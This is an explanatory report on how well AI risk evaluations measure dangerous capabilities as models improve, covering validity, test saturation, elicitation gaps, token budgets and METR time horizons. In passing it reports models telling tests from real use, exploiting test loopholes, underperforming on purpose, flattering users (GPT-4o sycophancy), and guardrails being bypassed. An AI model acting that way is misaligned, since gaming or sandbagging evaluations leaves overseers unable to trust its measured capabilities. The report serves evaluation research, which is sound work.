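# Measurement quality in AI risk evaluation as models grow more capable

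## What does an AI risk evaluation measure, and what makes the measurement good?

An AI risk evaluation is a test or study of how likely an AI model is to cause serious harm or help someone else cause it. AI developers run these evaluations before releasing a model, and government institutes and independent testing organisations run them too. Most evaluations concern help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over models.

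Companies and governments base release decisions partly on the results of these tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed. In 2025, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies did this without requiring proof that the models were dangerous. A poor measurement can therefore allow the release of a dangerous model or lead to unnecessary restrictions on a harmless one. Models also keep changing, so a test that was informative about one generation may be much less informative about the next.

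### Three kinds of test

Capability tests measure what a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition from philosophers, under which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". In virology, for example, researchers have found that leading models surpass PhD-level experts at helping to develop laboratory protocols, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with contributors from 13 countries.

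Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do. A capability score is weak evidence of this because, as *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out, a model may know how to explain building a weapon and still refrain. In a well-known failure in April 2025, OpenAI's tests missed excessive sycophancy in its model GPT-4o, meaning that the model flattered users and agreed with them too much. It went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm.

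Safeguard tests measure how well a model's protections, such as trained refusals and content filters, hold up. In one large competition, participants found over 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems already in public use. That count shows that the guardrails can be bypassed, but it does not give the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful goals that attackers achieve under stated conditions. Attack success rates are themselves hard to compare.

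Misuse generally leads to harm only if the model can help, it goes along with the request, and safeguards fail to stop it. A convincing finding that the model cannot help is therefore very valuable, because its willingness then hardly matters. But this argument stops holding as models improve. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues for measuring propensities directly because risk comes from sufficient capability combined with certain propensities. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* predicts that propensities will matter increasingly as fewer dangerous acts remain beyond a model's ability.

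### From a threat to a decision

A headline result such as "the model scored 40% on a biology test" comes from a six-stage process, and each stage can introduce a different error.

Testers begin a risk evaluation by describing who might do harm and how, for instance an untrained person who uses the model to get past a step where amateurs usually fail. They can miss a route to harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that many companies' safety frameworks concentrate on capabilities and propensities and pay less systematic attention to how people will deploy the model, with what access and tools.

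The tasks in an evaluation stand in for the threat because nobody can ethically stage the real thing. The typical error is to choose a task that doesn't match the skill of concern. For example, a test might ask a model to find mistakes that the testers planted in published laboratory protocols. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) observes that success on this task is not direct evidence that the model could help a user work out why an experiment failed. The two skills probably overlap, but how much they overlap is a separate question.

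The testers then try to draw out the ability through elicitation, which includes prompts, tools, computing time and sometimes further training. Too little elicitation produces a low score that reflects the testers' budget more than the model's ability. Ziosi and colleagues cite evaluations that gave models fewer attempts, less computing time or weaker tools than later users could realistically have.

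A human or automated grader scores each answer, and both make mistakes. Evaluators usually check an automated grader by comparing its scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

Interpretation turns the score into a statement about the model. The worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on how badly the model can behave, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The classic error in interpretation is to treat that lower bound as the worst case.

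Finally, somebody decides whether to release the model, hold it back or add protections. They can mistake a capability score for a level of risk. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on how to estimate it from a capability score. Bengio and colleagues add that there is no established way to check, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable.

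Overlooking a route to harm, eliciting a model's capabilities weakly, and mistaking a lower bound for an upper bound all make the model look safer than it is. Other errors make it look more dangerous. For example, multiple-choice questions let models reach right answers by shortcuts, which inflates their scores. The errors may partly cancel, but nobody can count on it, and the final score doesn't show which ones occurred.

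### Two questions and four terms

Batalis, a biochemist who writes about AI and biology, proposes reading evaluations the way a graduate-school journal club reads papers, by asking "What was actually measured?" and "What claims does that support?" In her example, many people cannot name the capital of Laos from memory, but most will pick it correctly from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Both questions test geographical knowledge, but a correct answer to the second does not support the claim that the person could answer the first. Similarly, a model's score on a multiple-choice biology benchmark may not show that it could answer the same questions without the options. Four terms make Batalis's two questions more precise.

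*Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports the claim that someone draws from a score. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises the tradition of the psychologist Samuel Messick, in which validity is a property of how a score is interpreted and used, not of the test itself. Messick named two main threats to validity. A test can leave out part of the attribute it is meant to measure, or its scores can depend on something else, such as whether the model saw the answers in training. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, presents a stricter rival definition by Denny Borsboom, under which a test is valid if the attribute exists and changes in it cause changes in the score. This definition gives evaluators a clear check, which is whether a more dangerous model would really score higher. Messick's definition suits release decisions better, because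 the same score can support the claim that a model knows the textbook without supporting the claim that it is no help to a novice.

Writers on AI often divide validity further. The first *Singapore Consensus* (2025) separates internal validity (the score reflects ability rather than quirks of the test), external validity (the result carries over to real use) and construct validity (the test captures an abstract concept such as deception). Construct validity is especially hard to establish for propensities. A rubric in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) scores studies on whether they can distinguish strategic deception from sycophancy, and whether they have addressed more mundane explanations such as memorisation or obedience to instructions. Even a study with the rubric's top mark merits only "moderate confidence".

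*Reliability* is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Language models' answers vary from run to run, even with the randomness setting at zero, and averages can hide this variation. When the US standards agency NIST analysed results from 22 models, it found that a group of them averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about reading tables and a set about formal logic, but answered individual table questions more consistently than individual logic questions. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) notes that a test can also be reliable without being valid, returning the same number every time while measuring the wrong thing.

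*Bias* is error that is consistently in one direction. Asking more questions reduces random error but not bias. If the prompts suit a model badly, a test with ten thousand questions will give a very precise estimate of the model's ability that is still too low.

The *estimand* is the true quantity that a reported number stands for, and it is easy to leave unstated. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) shows that one accuracy figure can stand for two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Suppose a model gets 140 of 200 questions right and gives the same answers every time. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%, with nothing left to estimate. For generalized accuracy, the 200 questions are only a sample, so the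 standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 64% to 76%. NIST found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is nearly always the relevant quantity for risk, since an attacker will not be limited to the test questions. But it still measures only how well a model answers questions, and estimating harm takes a further step.

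Put together:

reported score = estimand + bias + random error

A measurement is better when the last two terms are small and the estimand closely matches the risk people care about. Statistics can do a lot about random error, but whether the estimand matches the risk is mostly a matter of argument. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which reviews 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that when this match is weak, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

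### Constant measurement quality

Measurement quality stays constant between two models if the evaluation of the newer one supports the same kind of claim with the same chance of error. Meeting this standard may require changing the test.

A hypothetical example shows why rerunning an old test does not achieve this. A developer wants to claim that a model gives novices no meaningful help, and accepts a score below 50% as sufficient evidence. Suppose a dangerous model from last year would have scored below 50% in only 5% of cases. This year's model works best with long reasoning and with tools that the old test does not provide, so a dangerous model of this type would score below 50% in 20% of cases. Both models score 45% on the same questions with the same code, but the risk of missing a dangerous model has quadrupled.

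Results from a prompt that works badly on a model are poor evidence of what the model could do with a better prompt, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has ten governmental members, including the US, the UK and the EU. Scores can also become less accurate even if the test stays the same. Questions leak into training data and push scores up. Models reach the top of the scale, so the test no longer tells them apart. According to Bengio and colleagues, newer models also distinguish tests from real use more often than older ones did, and more often exploit loopholes in the tests.

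Changing the test may also mean that old and new results are no longer comparable. The International Network's guide suggests that testers keep the scoring fixed, with the same criteria and graders for every model, but lets them adapt the prompts and settings to each model when the aim is to find out what it can do. This seems right in principle, but the scoring can't always stay fixed, since the guide also accepts that rubrics for open-ended tasks may need refining once testers see the first outputs. Testers who refine a rubric then have to regrade the older models' answers, which requires having saved them.

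Reserving questions for the final score also increases its random error. The guide recommends reserving perhaps 20 to 30% of the questions, so that testers don't tune prompts on the ones that produce the score. A 200-question test then has about 50 left for the final score, and at 70% accuracy the standard error doubles from 3.2 points to about 6.5. This reduces bias, but testers need several hundred more questions to bring the standard error back down to 3.2 points.

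### The state of the science

Three broad reviews of this field have appeared since early 2025, and none describes it as mature. The 2025 edition of the *Singapore Consensus* found that measurement of AI risk generally lacked standardisation, repeatability and precision. It also judged current tests "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". The 2026 edition repeats that sentence word for word.

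Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests and how they perform in the world. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are supposed to, good scores do not reliably predict real behaviour, and testing before release cannot reveal every way a model might fail. Their strongest evidence for the second point is a study of models trained to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models.

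Ziosi and colleagues come closest to addressing the problem of constant quality. They list as an open problem how to keep capability assessments valid and reproducible as systems grow more capable, and classify it under lack of scientific consensus. On their account, experts have yet to agree on what testers should do, so better compliance would not be enough.

The agreement among the three documents is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because some of the same people worked on them. Stephen Casper is a lead writer of the 2026 Singapore document, a member of the writing group for the *International AI Safety Report* and a co-author of *Open Problems*. Yoshua Bengio chairs the safety report and sits on the Singapore steering committee. But NIST, working on practical standards, reached much the same conclusion. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST, 2026)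 describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

Official guidance has since become more concrete, mainly on the easier parts of evaluation. The International Network's guide gives detailed advice on choosing tasks, eliciting abilities and scoring answers in automated capability tests. It leaves propensity and safeguard tests for possible later publications and does not cover how to interpret results.

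## Can a test still show that a model is safe once models score near the top?

Many tests for dangerous capabilities are rule-out tests. The testers choose a task that any dangerous model should manage, such as answering difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses, and see whether the model fails. Failure is evidence of safety if the testers tried hard enough to get the model to succeed. A pass is much weaker evidence of danger, because the task is easier than causing real harm and many harmless models may pass it.

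Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. They give it a capability test that a dangerous model would fail 5% of the time and a harmless one 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a fail lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 2%, while a pass raises it only to about 32%. If models in general improve until harmless ones also fail just 5% of the time, the test is saturated. A pass then leaves the chance at 20%, so the test no longer helps show whether the model is dangerous.

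In biology, written test scores alone have not shown how dangerous a model is. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models beat experts on a range of biology and chemistry tests, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. In one study the guide describes, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage task. This result does not rule out an effect from those models, and today's models are much stronger.

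### Why 97 and 99 are the same score

If one model solves 97 of 100 tasks and another solves 99, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 91% to 99% for the first model and about 95% to 100% for the second. These intervals overlap so much that testers cannot tell the models apart. Testers would need roughly 750 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 97% and 99%, or somewhat fewer if both models attempt the same tasks.

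A difference of two percentage points can matter a lot when scores are near 100%. If an attack took 20 steps of this difficulty in a row, with no chance to recover from a mistake, a model that succeeds at 97% of steps would complete the attack 54% of the time, while one that succeeds at 99% would complete it 82% of the time.

Adding tasks of the same difficulty narrows the uncertainty intervals around scores, but a model that can only just do these tasks and one that could do far harder ones will still both score 99. A safety claim depends mainly on how far the model's ability extends beyond the test, and the score gives almost no information about that.

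### What developers did when their tests saturated

Automated AI research is the clearest case. Anthropic sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASL). To release Claude Opus 4.6 under the third level in February 2026, it had to rule out a degree of autonomy that would call for the fourth. gu-log's blog post *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission in the system card that the model had saturated most of the automated evaluations, which "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out ASL-4 level autonomy". Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards in detail, reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic based its decision on a survey of its own employees. Mowshowitz thought the decision was right but that "the system for that has broken down". Unlike a test score, employees' judgments have no maximum, but these employees worked for the company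 that wanted to release the model.

Anthropic also changed its policy that month. The new version puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the evaluation chapter in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. That model, from April, was the first that Anthropic assessed under the new policy.

In June, Anthropic judged that its next model, Claude Mythos 5, was still well below the company's human engineers at AI research and that its abilities were on the expected trend. It said outside testing by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, was consistent with this. But METR (2026) had run Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR did think the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several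 weeks. It based this view partly on past trends and partly on a little extra evidence from Anthropic, so its agreement is weaker support for Anthropic's judgment than it seems.

METR's later assessments relied even more on the developer. For Mythos 5.1, in September, METR (2026) worked mainly from Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and ran a few of its own tests over ten business days. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) gave most weight to information from Anthropic and to a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest in training a small language model quickly. The Speedrun is a sensible choice because a speed contest has no perfect score, so it can keep distinguishing between strong models. METR found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers. It thought full automation of AI research was unlikely, but said it was uncertain about this.

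Anthropic's current threshold for AI research is based on the rate of AI progress, not a task score. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company will have met it when AI progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" this condition, and Cotra, who works at METR, argues that it already has. A rate of progress cannot saturate, but it describes a whole company, so it provides little evidence about whether a particular model is safe to release.

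#### Cyberattack

Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, with 30 attempts at each, and 66% of CyberGym, another test, on the first attempt. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of the model's system card, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression". That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the CyberGym score, which seems to leave room for improvement. The critique also points out that Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyber risk at any safety level, so even a good test would not have triggered a predetermined response.

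OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to capability levels, one of which is called High. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026, reached High in cybersecurity, but it couldn't rule this out, so it applied the High safeguards in that field for the first time. The testing company Irregular reports in *Model Evaluation* that the model was strong on single tasks but completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench. A test on which every model scores zero is no better at ranking models than one on which they all score 100. But a zero is far more useful for ruling out danger, because the argument that a model is safe depends on showing that it fails at dangerous tasks.

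By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder one, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. It was the first OpenAI model to reach the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity, and OpenAI planned to open the most advanced cyber work to a group of testers first. The perfect score on ExploitBench sets only a lower bound on Astra's ability, while the 42.4% on ExploitGym leaves room to measure whether the next model is better.

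#### Biology

Anthropic calls help with known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and help with novel ones CB-2. It treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and acknowledged that the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than before.

In July, Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5 with Mythos 5 and concluded that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk. It applied the same protections as for an earlier model, Opus 4.8. *Parv Mahajan's Shortform* accepts the conclusion but calls the reasoning deeply flawed. Opus 5 had matched or beaten Mythos 5 on nearly every automated test, and Anthropic had skipped the trials with human participants for lack of time. The objection is strongest for tests where models score near the top, because a more dangerous model would get the same score as Mythos 5.

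*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of Anthropic's expert trials for Mythos 5.2. Participants had 16 hours to complete a demanding scientific task with the model's help. In one scenario, about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report produced with this or any earlier model had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

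This test is much better than a saturated quiz because a feasibility score of 3 leaves plenty of room for higher scores. But it is small. Even if the 16 participants count as independent, the 95% interval around 13 of 16 runs from about 54% to 96%. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what higher number would have changed the decision. Without an answer, nobody outside the company can tell how close the result came to changing it.

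### Time horizons when the long tasks run out

Replacing a saturated test usually interrupts the record of progress. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test that became too easy for models. On a harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam, the best score rose from 13.4% at the exam's release in early 2025 to 44.7% about a year later. There is no obvious way to convert points on one exam into points on the other.

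METR's time horizon avoids this problem by measuring difficulty in human working time. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of software tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate against task length and finds the length at which the model would succeed half the time. The result is the amount of human labour that the model can replace with 50% reliability, not how long the model can work alone.

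The method works well when the model fails a good share of the longer tasks. If the model solves most of them, the curve crosses 50% near or beyond the longest task, and the estimate depends heavily on the curve's assumed shape. This has been a problem since at least the start of 2026. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less.

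In January, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Earlier intervals had spanned a factor of about two in each direction. This one extends a factor of 2.7 below the estimate and 4.2 above it, so the uncertainty is greatest at the upper end, which is the end that matters for ruling out danger. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post, counted only 14 tasks in the range that determined the result at the time, so one extra success would raise the success rate in that range by seven percentage points.

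METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports new time-horizon estimates from an enlarged set of tasks. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and that for Opus 4.5 by 11%, while those for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The estimated doubling time since 2024 also fell from 109 days to 89.

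Two outside analyses have since examined the time-horizon scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. In the refit, difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

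The other analysis concerns the times humans take to complete the tasks, which METR treats as known exactly. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in these times widens the intervals by 14%, and that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between individuals would move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The measure is therefore better at showing how fast models are improving than how capable any one model is, but a release decision depends on the capability of a particular model. In a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

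### Why harder tests cost more

Companies are responding with harder tests, but models quickly outgrow them. The security company Armadin told Axios (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*) that its AI agents had passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 it considered these benchmarks "totally saturated". The same article cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which warns that models now take only months to outgrow tests that were expected to stay hard for years.

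Materials for harder tests also cost more. A realistic hacking test needs software flaws that are not already public, because published ones may be in a model's training data. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, received a request for a "hard mode" of a popular benchmark that would use serious unpublished flaws. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, says that a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that rival bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. At one flaw per task, the flaws alone for a 100-task test would cost $5 million to $10 million. Each flaw also becomes much less useful for testing once somebody publishes it.

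One AI company told Canal not to worry, because its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet. That would be cheap, but the model would be helping to write its own test, and the test would miss any flaw the model could not find.

Long tasks are expensive partly because people have to do them. To time 100 tasks of 40 hours each, with three people attempting every task, testers would have to pay for 12,000 hours of skilled work, or about six working years. Longer tasks also use more computing time per attempt. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks, often through a single connection with usage limits that they share with other testers. They may not be able to run even a good hard test in full.

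### A model of testing over time

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a way to calculate what a gap in testing costs. They place danger on a single scale and call the model's true level *y*. Each stretch of the scale has a detection rate *r*, which is high where testers have many sensitive tests and low where they have few. The testers' estimate is the highest level of danger that any test has revealed. It can never exceed *y*, because the authors assume that tests above the model's true level always fail. The chance that the estimate is no higher than some level *x* is:

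P(estimate ≤ *x*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *x* to *y*

The testers miss everything between *x* and *y* only if every test in that range misses. If the detection rate is a constant *k*, the estimate is too low by about 1/*k* on average. If a model has passed a danger threshold by a distance *d*, the chance that the testers still haven't noticed is exp(−*kd*).

One worked example uses a scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold at 5. With a constant detection rate of 2, testers notice that the threshold has been crossed after an average of half a step of AI progress. With a rate of 0.5, the average delay is 1.5 steps, and there is an 8% chance that they never notice before the scale ends. Even rather weak testing works well, as long as it continues to the top of the scale.

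It does much worse if the top of the scale is thinly tested. Suppose the detection rate falls to 0.1 above level 6 because nobody had the resources to build tests for that range. The weaker programme then misses the crossing altogether with probability exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or about 41%. The stronger one misses it only 9% of the time, because it has good tests for the first unit of the scale past the threshold. Above level 6, both programmes underestimate the danger by an amount that grows almost as fast as the danger itself. If the threshold itself is above level 6, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80%.

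Rerunning old tests achieves little in this model because, once an AI system has moved up the scale, the results of tests below its previous level are already known. Only tests between the old level and the new one can add information. Putting all the effort into the top of the scale, however, leaves testers with a poor idea of the danger until it is already high. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the money between tests just above the current frontier and tests for much more severe dangers.

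The numbers are invented for illustration, and the authors say that measuring real detection rates would be hard. The model also leaves out false alarms and puts danger on a single scale, which is crude because an AI model might be excellent at finding software flaws and poor at planning a long attack, as GPT-5.3-Codex was. These details do not much affect the qualitative result, which is that a testing programme can look reliable for years and then deteriorate abruptly when models pass its hardest good test.

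### The assumption that warning signs come first

Like most rule-out tests, a single scale rests on the assumption that models acquire easier, less harmful abilities before dangerous ones. Testers look for these easier abilities, known as precursors, and treat their absence as a sign that the next, somewhat larger model will also be safe. On this view, a saturated test has served its purpose because it has detected the precursor while the developer still has some time before the dangerous ability appears.

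Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that confidence that tests will give warning before a model becomes dangerous is unjustified. A warning requires a measurable precursor to the danger, and testers have to detect it early enough to act. They describe two ways this can fail. The precursor and the danger may both appear between one scheduled test and the next. Or a common cause may produce both at once, such as a better way of using an existing model, which requires no new training. For loss of control the timing is even tighter, because a misaligned model could cause harm inside the company before the tests that precede a release.

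Recent cyber testing is mildly encouraging on this point because the warning came some months ahead. In early 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex was strong on isolated hacking tasks but could not complete Irregular's scenarios. OpenAI raised its safeguards then, and GPT-6 Astra did not reach the Critical level until later that year. But hacking is unusually easy to divide into small tasks with checkable answers, so one success there is weak evidence about biology or AI research, where the precursors are less obvious.

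### Precautions without proof

A saturated test can still justify a decision. If testers can no longer rule out danger, the developer can treat the model as dangerous, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. In the example at the start, a pass on the saturated test left a 20% chance that the model was dangerous. Safeguards that would prevent the harm are then worth having if they cost less than a fifth of the damage a dangerous model would do without them. Safeguards against a catastrophe easily meet that condition, so the developer can justify them without further measurement.

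This reply seems correct, but it depends on who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic also found that its tests could not rule out the next level of autonomy for Opus 4.6. It prepared a report on the risk of sabotage, one of the requirements of that level, but did not put the full ASL-4 protections in place. An inconclusive test leads to precautions only if the developer has committed to acting as though the model has the capability.

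The precautions also have drawbacks. Restricting a model's hacking ability hampers the people who defend networks, and OpenAI says it wants to keep the same capabilities easily available to them. A saturated test cannot help a developer decide how much restriction is justified, because it cannot distinguish a model that barely needs the safeguards from one that needs far stronger ones. A developer also cannot move up a level once it reaches the top of its scale, as OpenAI already has for cybersecurity with GPT-6 Astra.

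## How hard must testers try before a low score means low capability?

Replacing a saturated test with a harder one helps only if the testers get the model to do its best. A model may get the same low score on a hacking task because it lacks the skill, ran out of computing time, had no way to run its own code, or misunderstood an unclear prompt.

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a model achieves in a test and what it could achieve with the best methods available. Its size depends on the prompts, tools, further training, number of attempts and token budget that testers use (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes). It also depends on the scaffold, the program that passes the model's commands to its tools and returns the results. Testers can never be sure they have found the best combination, so a capability score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

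A score is a lower bound on what users could get from a model only if testers give the model no help that real users would lack. If a tester tells the model after each attempt whether its answer was right, or counts the best of ten answers, the score may be higher than a user who can't recognise a right answer would get. Luck and leaked questions can also inflate a score. But most shortcomings in elicitation lower it, and a model can also lower it by underperforming on purpose.

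### Same model, bigger budget

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues measured part of this gap at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, using the same scaffold and prompts for all six. Each model attempted each task ten times. They told the model whether its submitted answers were correct in five of those attempts, but not in the other five. In every attempt, the model could keep submitting answers until it ran out of tokens or started repeating itself.

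The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget went beyond the largest one that published evaluations typically use.

| Benchmark | Usual budget per run (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
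| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics result is uncertain because it comes from only 12 tasks, and the gain was 11.7 points plus or minus 11.0. Scores on the two software tests probably rose little because their usual token budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on these tests rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

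On HealthBench, unlike the other benchmarks, giving a model hundreds of times more tokens than the tiny usual budget in one run made almost no difference. But when McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten separate runs and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%. The same change raised the rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. So when a score stops rising with a larger budget, using the budget differently may still raise it.

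Whether those extra successes matter for risk depends on whether the user can recognize them. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack worked, so counting the best of ten attempts is a fair way to test hacking. The same method overstates the value of medical advice to a novice, who may not know which of ten answers is good.

The best testing method also changes between model generations. On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from separate runs than older models did, and on FrontierMath the three newest did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. Testers who keep using the method that worked best for older models can therefore underestimate newer ones, even if they put in as much effort.

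### Why a fixed budget understates newer models more

Hacking tests show the effect of budget most strongly. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports results from AISI and Irregular, which ran their private tasks with far larger limits than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models from before November 2025 gained something from the larger limits, but models from that month could productively use 10 to 50 times the typical budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

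A limit of 50 million tokens was still too low to find the models' maximum performance on hacking tasks. McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models on 71 tasks and found that all ten were still improving at that limit, by at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens.

Capping a model's token budget lowers its score only if the model would have made good use of the extra tokens. Earlier models often lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake, so stopping them early hardly changed their scores. Stopping early lowers the score much more for a model that can notice an error, go back and try something else.

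Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any model needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a better model would outperform others on those tasks. AISI's test The Last Ones is a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. At a cap of 2.5 million, a model capable of the whole attack and a model capable of half of it would both fail.

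AISI expresses the effect as a time horizon, here the length of hacking task on which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14, or 2.8 doublings. In February 2026, AISI had estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. At that rate, it would take about 13 months of progress to produce the same increase.

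The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens, it would double about every 2.9 months at 50 million. After a year, the horizon would have grown about sixfold at the smaller budget and seventeenfold at the larger one, so the factor by which the smaller-budget test understates the model would have nearly tripled. This is only an illustration, since the two trends come from different periods, but it shows how a test with a fixed budget can miss a growing share of what models can do.

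Testers also can't simply keep raising the token budget until the score stops rising. The success rates AISI reports increase roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling of tokens adds about the same number of points. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If that pattern continued, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

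### When better tools make no difference

Extra effort sometimes fails to raise a model's score. Critics of METR's time horizons had suspected that its plain, general-purpose scaffolds held models back, since AI companies have worked hard on coding agents for their own models. METR (2026) tested this in February by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, on the same tasks it had already run with its own scaffolds.

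METR resampled the results many times to see how often each specialised agent came out ahead. Claude Code did so in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result.

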